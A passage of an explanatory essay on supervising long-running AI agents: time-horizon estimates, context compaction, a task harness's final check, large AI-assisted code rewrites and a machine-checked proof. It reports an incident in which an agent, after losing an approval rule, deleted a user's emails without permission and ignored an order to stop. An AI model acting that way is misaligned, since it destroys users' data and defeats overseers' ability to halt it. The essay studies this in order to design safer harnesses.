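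In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons are also much shorter in everyday research. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. The comparison is indirect because Naam estimated the METR figures from another index of model ability. Critics have also objected that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, a gap this large is a good reason to measure an agent on the work it will do before leaving it alone for long.

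### Instructions lost in a summary

When the context is nearly full, many harnesses replace the older history with a summary written by a model, much as Yan proposed. Developers call this compaction. The summary mainly keeps what seems useful for the current work.

A rule such as "ask me before you delete anything" is easy to lose in this process. The rule has no effect while an agent is only reading and sorting, so a summary of that work may leave it out. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 study, *Governance Decay*, which found that compaction can silently erase safety rules this way. Nothing looks wrong until the agent reaches an action that the rule would have prevented.

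The risk of losing the rule grows with the length of the job. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, the rule has about a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions and, by the horizon formula, a 50% chance of surviving about 14. A handoff to a subagent can lose the rule in the same way.

An agent appears to have lost such an instruction in February 2026. Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Yue asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing without approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. According to Yue's posts on X, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. Yue messaged it from a phone to stop, but it continued until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it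 there.

The explanation is Yue's own, but it fits how compaction works. The test inbox could not have revealed the problem because it was too small to trigger a compaction. The case also shows the weakness of safeguards that exist only as text. The approval rule and the order to stop were both messages that the model had to read and follow, whereas ending the program on the computer did not depend on the model's compliance.

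Harnesses can protect an instruction by keeping it outside the text they summarise. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that compresses older exchanges when the context is 90% full but always keeps the system's instructions, the user's original request and the most recent steps. This protects rules in the original request, but a rule the user adds halfway through can be lost unless the harness copies it somewhere permanent.

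Enforcing the rule in software is safer still. If every deletion had needed to pass a gate like SoundGate, forgetting the rule would have done no harm. Developers can build such gates for rules about particular actions, such as deleting or paying. Vaguer instructions, such as "be careful with messages from my family", still depend on the model remembering and understanding them.

### One check at the end of the job

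OneDayAgent also shows how much a check can miss. It splits an everyday request, such as preparing a report or editing slides, into at most six subtasks and does them in order. Each subtask passes on its answer and any files it made, but not the full history. A model then compares the finished product with the original request. If it finds a defect, the harness repairs that part without redoing every subtask.

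In one run, the agent had to update a presentation about the meanings of flowers. The first subtask collected the text and images, but the editing subtask failed with a file error. The final check detected that the presentation was missing, and the repair step created it from the material already collected.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 104 tasks with the model GLM-5.2, switching parts of the harness on and off. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

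| Version | Score | Average time | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting, no final check | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes | 28.4 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes | 45.7 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes | 29.3 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes | 51.6 |

The final check alone improved results as much as splitting alone, with far less extra work. Together they gained less than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because they corrected some of the same mistakes. Neither always helped, since the version with only the final check beat the full system on 17 tasks.

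The full system's check accepted 95 of the 104 results the first time and sent nine for repair, six of which then passed. But only 58 results earned a perfect score, so at least 37 of the 95 had some fault. Many of these faults may have been minor, but in a longer job, later work would build on them.

The harness used compaction in 35 tasks, and scores did not fall as the number of compactions rose. This suggests that the summaries kept most of what the tasks needed, but the scores did not specifically measure whether the agent remembered a rule about asking permission. The test is also weak evidence about jobs of several thousand steps, because it involved only about 52 tool calls per task.

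### Rewriting large programs

Software rewrites in 2026 provide better evidence about very long jobs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Porting the original's roughly 535,000 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and that the AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

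One person could not have checked the Bun port by reading it, because reading 535,000 lines at ten lines a minute for eight hours a day would take about 111 days. The supervising engineer therefore had to rely mainly on automatic checks and spend their time on problems that those checks revealed or could not detect.

Rewrites are well suited to this kind of checking. The old program is already divided into files and functions, which supply much of the decomposition tree. It also shows what the new program should do, so developers can run both on the same input and compare the results. Rust's compiler rejects code whose parts don't fit together and catches many memory errors.

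These checks still have gaps. A compiler would accept a function that wrongly reads the month before the day, and comparing the new program with the old one would reveal the mistake only if somebody tried an ambiguous date. If the old program had the same fault, their outputs would match. A new product has no old version to compare it with, so success with rewrites doesn't show that an agent could build a program of the same size from a short description.

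Mistakes in a rewrite are also easy to reverse before release, because developers keep the old version and can discard a faulty change without affecting any user. After release, a mistake can damage users' data or interrupt their work, so the last check before release matters more than earlier ones.

### A proof with every step checked

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows what an almost completely reliable check makes possible. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

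If each of the 17 million lines were one unchecked step, the horizon formula would require an error rate of about one in 25 million lines for a 50% chance that all of them were right. Lean removes this requirement by rejecting any step that doesn't follow, so a wrong step leads to another attempt and can't affect the rest of the proof. An agent that got each step right only half the time would need two attempts per step on average, regardless of the proof's length.

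Lean also makes local repair reliable. A long proof contains many smaller results, called lemmas, each with an exact statement. Other parts of the proof rely only on that statement, so an agent can replace a lemma's proof without affecting them. The format of the invoice file, by contrast, did not capture everything that later steps relied on.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people must confirm that this statement means what mathematicians intend. They also need to check the definitions it uses and any assumptions the proof adds. Lean also can't show which lemmas will be useful, so an agent could spend weeks proving correct but useless results. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, although Claude was well ahead by the end.

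The Lean check saved people from having to read 17 million lines, which would take one person nearly ten years at ten lines a minute for eight hours a day. A version posted five days later had 76,000 lines, which would take about 16 days. Mathematicians may want to read the shorter version to understand the argument, but they don't have to read either one to know that the steps are correct.

### Checks, reversibility and human attention

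| Operation | Quality of the check | Reversibility | Human attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | Almost complete for every step | Failed attempts have no outside effects | Guiding the approach and checking the statement |
| Software rewrites | Good where a compiler or comparison can expose an error | Easy before release, harder afterwards | One engineer directing the work, with a team's support at GitHub |
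| OneDayAgent | Moderate, with one check by a model at the end | Mostly easy, because the results are files | None needed during the run |
| Yue's inbox | None that the agent could not bypass | Deletions took effect immediately | Noticed the problem but had trouble stopping it |

The cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed. Companies are also more likely to describe a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned, so the examples don't reveal how often such projects succeed. The inbox case is a single failure, and many people may have used the same assistant without trouble.

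Still, people in the successful projects set the direction and left most of the checking to software, so no one had to watch every step. Yue was paying attention but could not prevent the deletions because the agent could act faster than Yue could stop it. In long jobs, human attention seems most useful when the harness makes the agent wait for it.

The effect of length also depends on whether the added work follows the same rules. If the invoice company moved ten years of records instead of one, it would have 36,500 dates instead of 3,650, but they might all follow the same rule. An accountant could protect them all by spending a few minutes checking that rule against the old system. If the old system had changed its date format halfway through, the accountant would need to check each period separately. A ten-year job can need little more supervision than a one-year job if someone finds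 out where the rules change.

The reminders don't benefit in the same way. Each one depends on whether a particular customer has paid, disputed the bill or agreed a later date, and this can change while the agent is working. A check made on the first day may be out of date by the fifth, so the harness should check each account again just before the reminder goes out.
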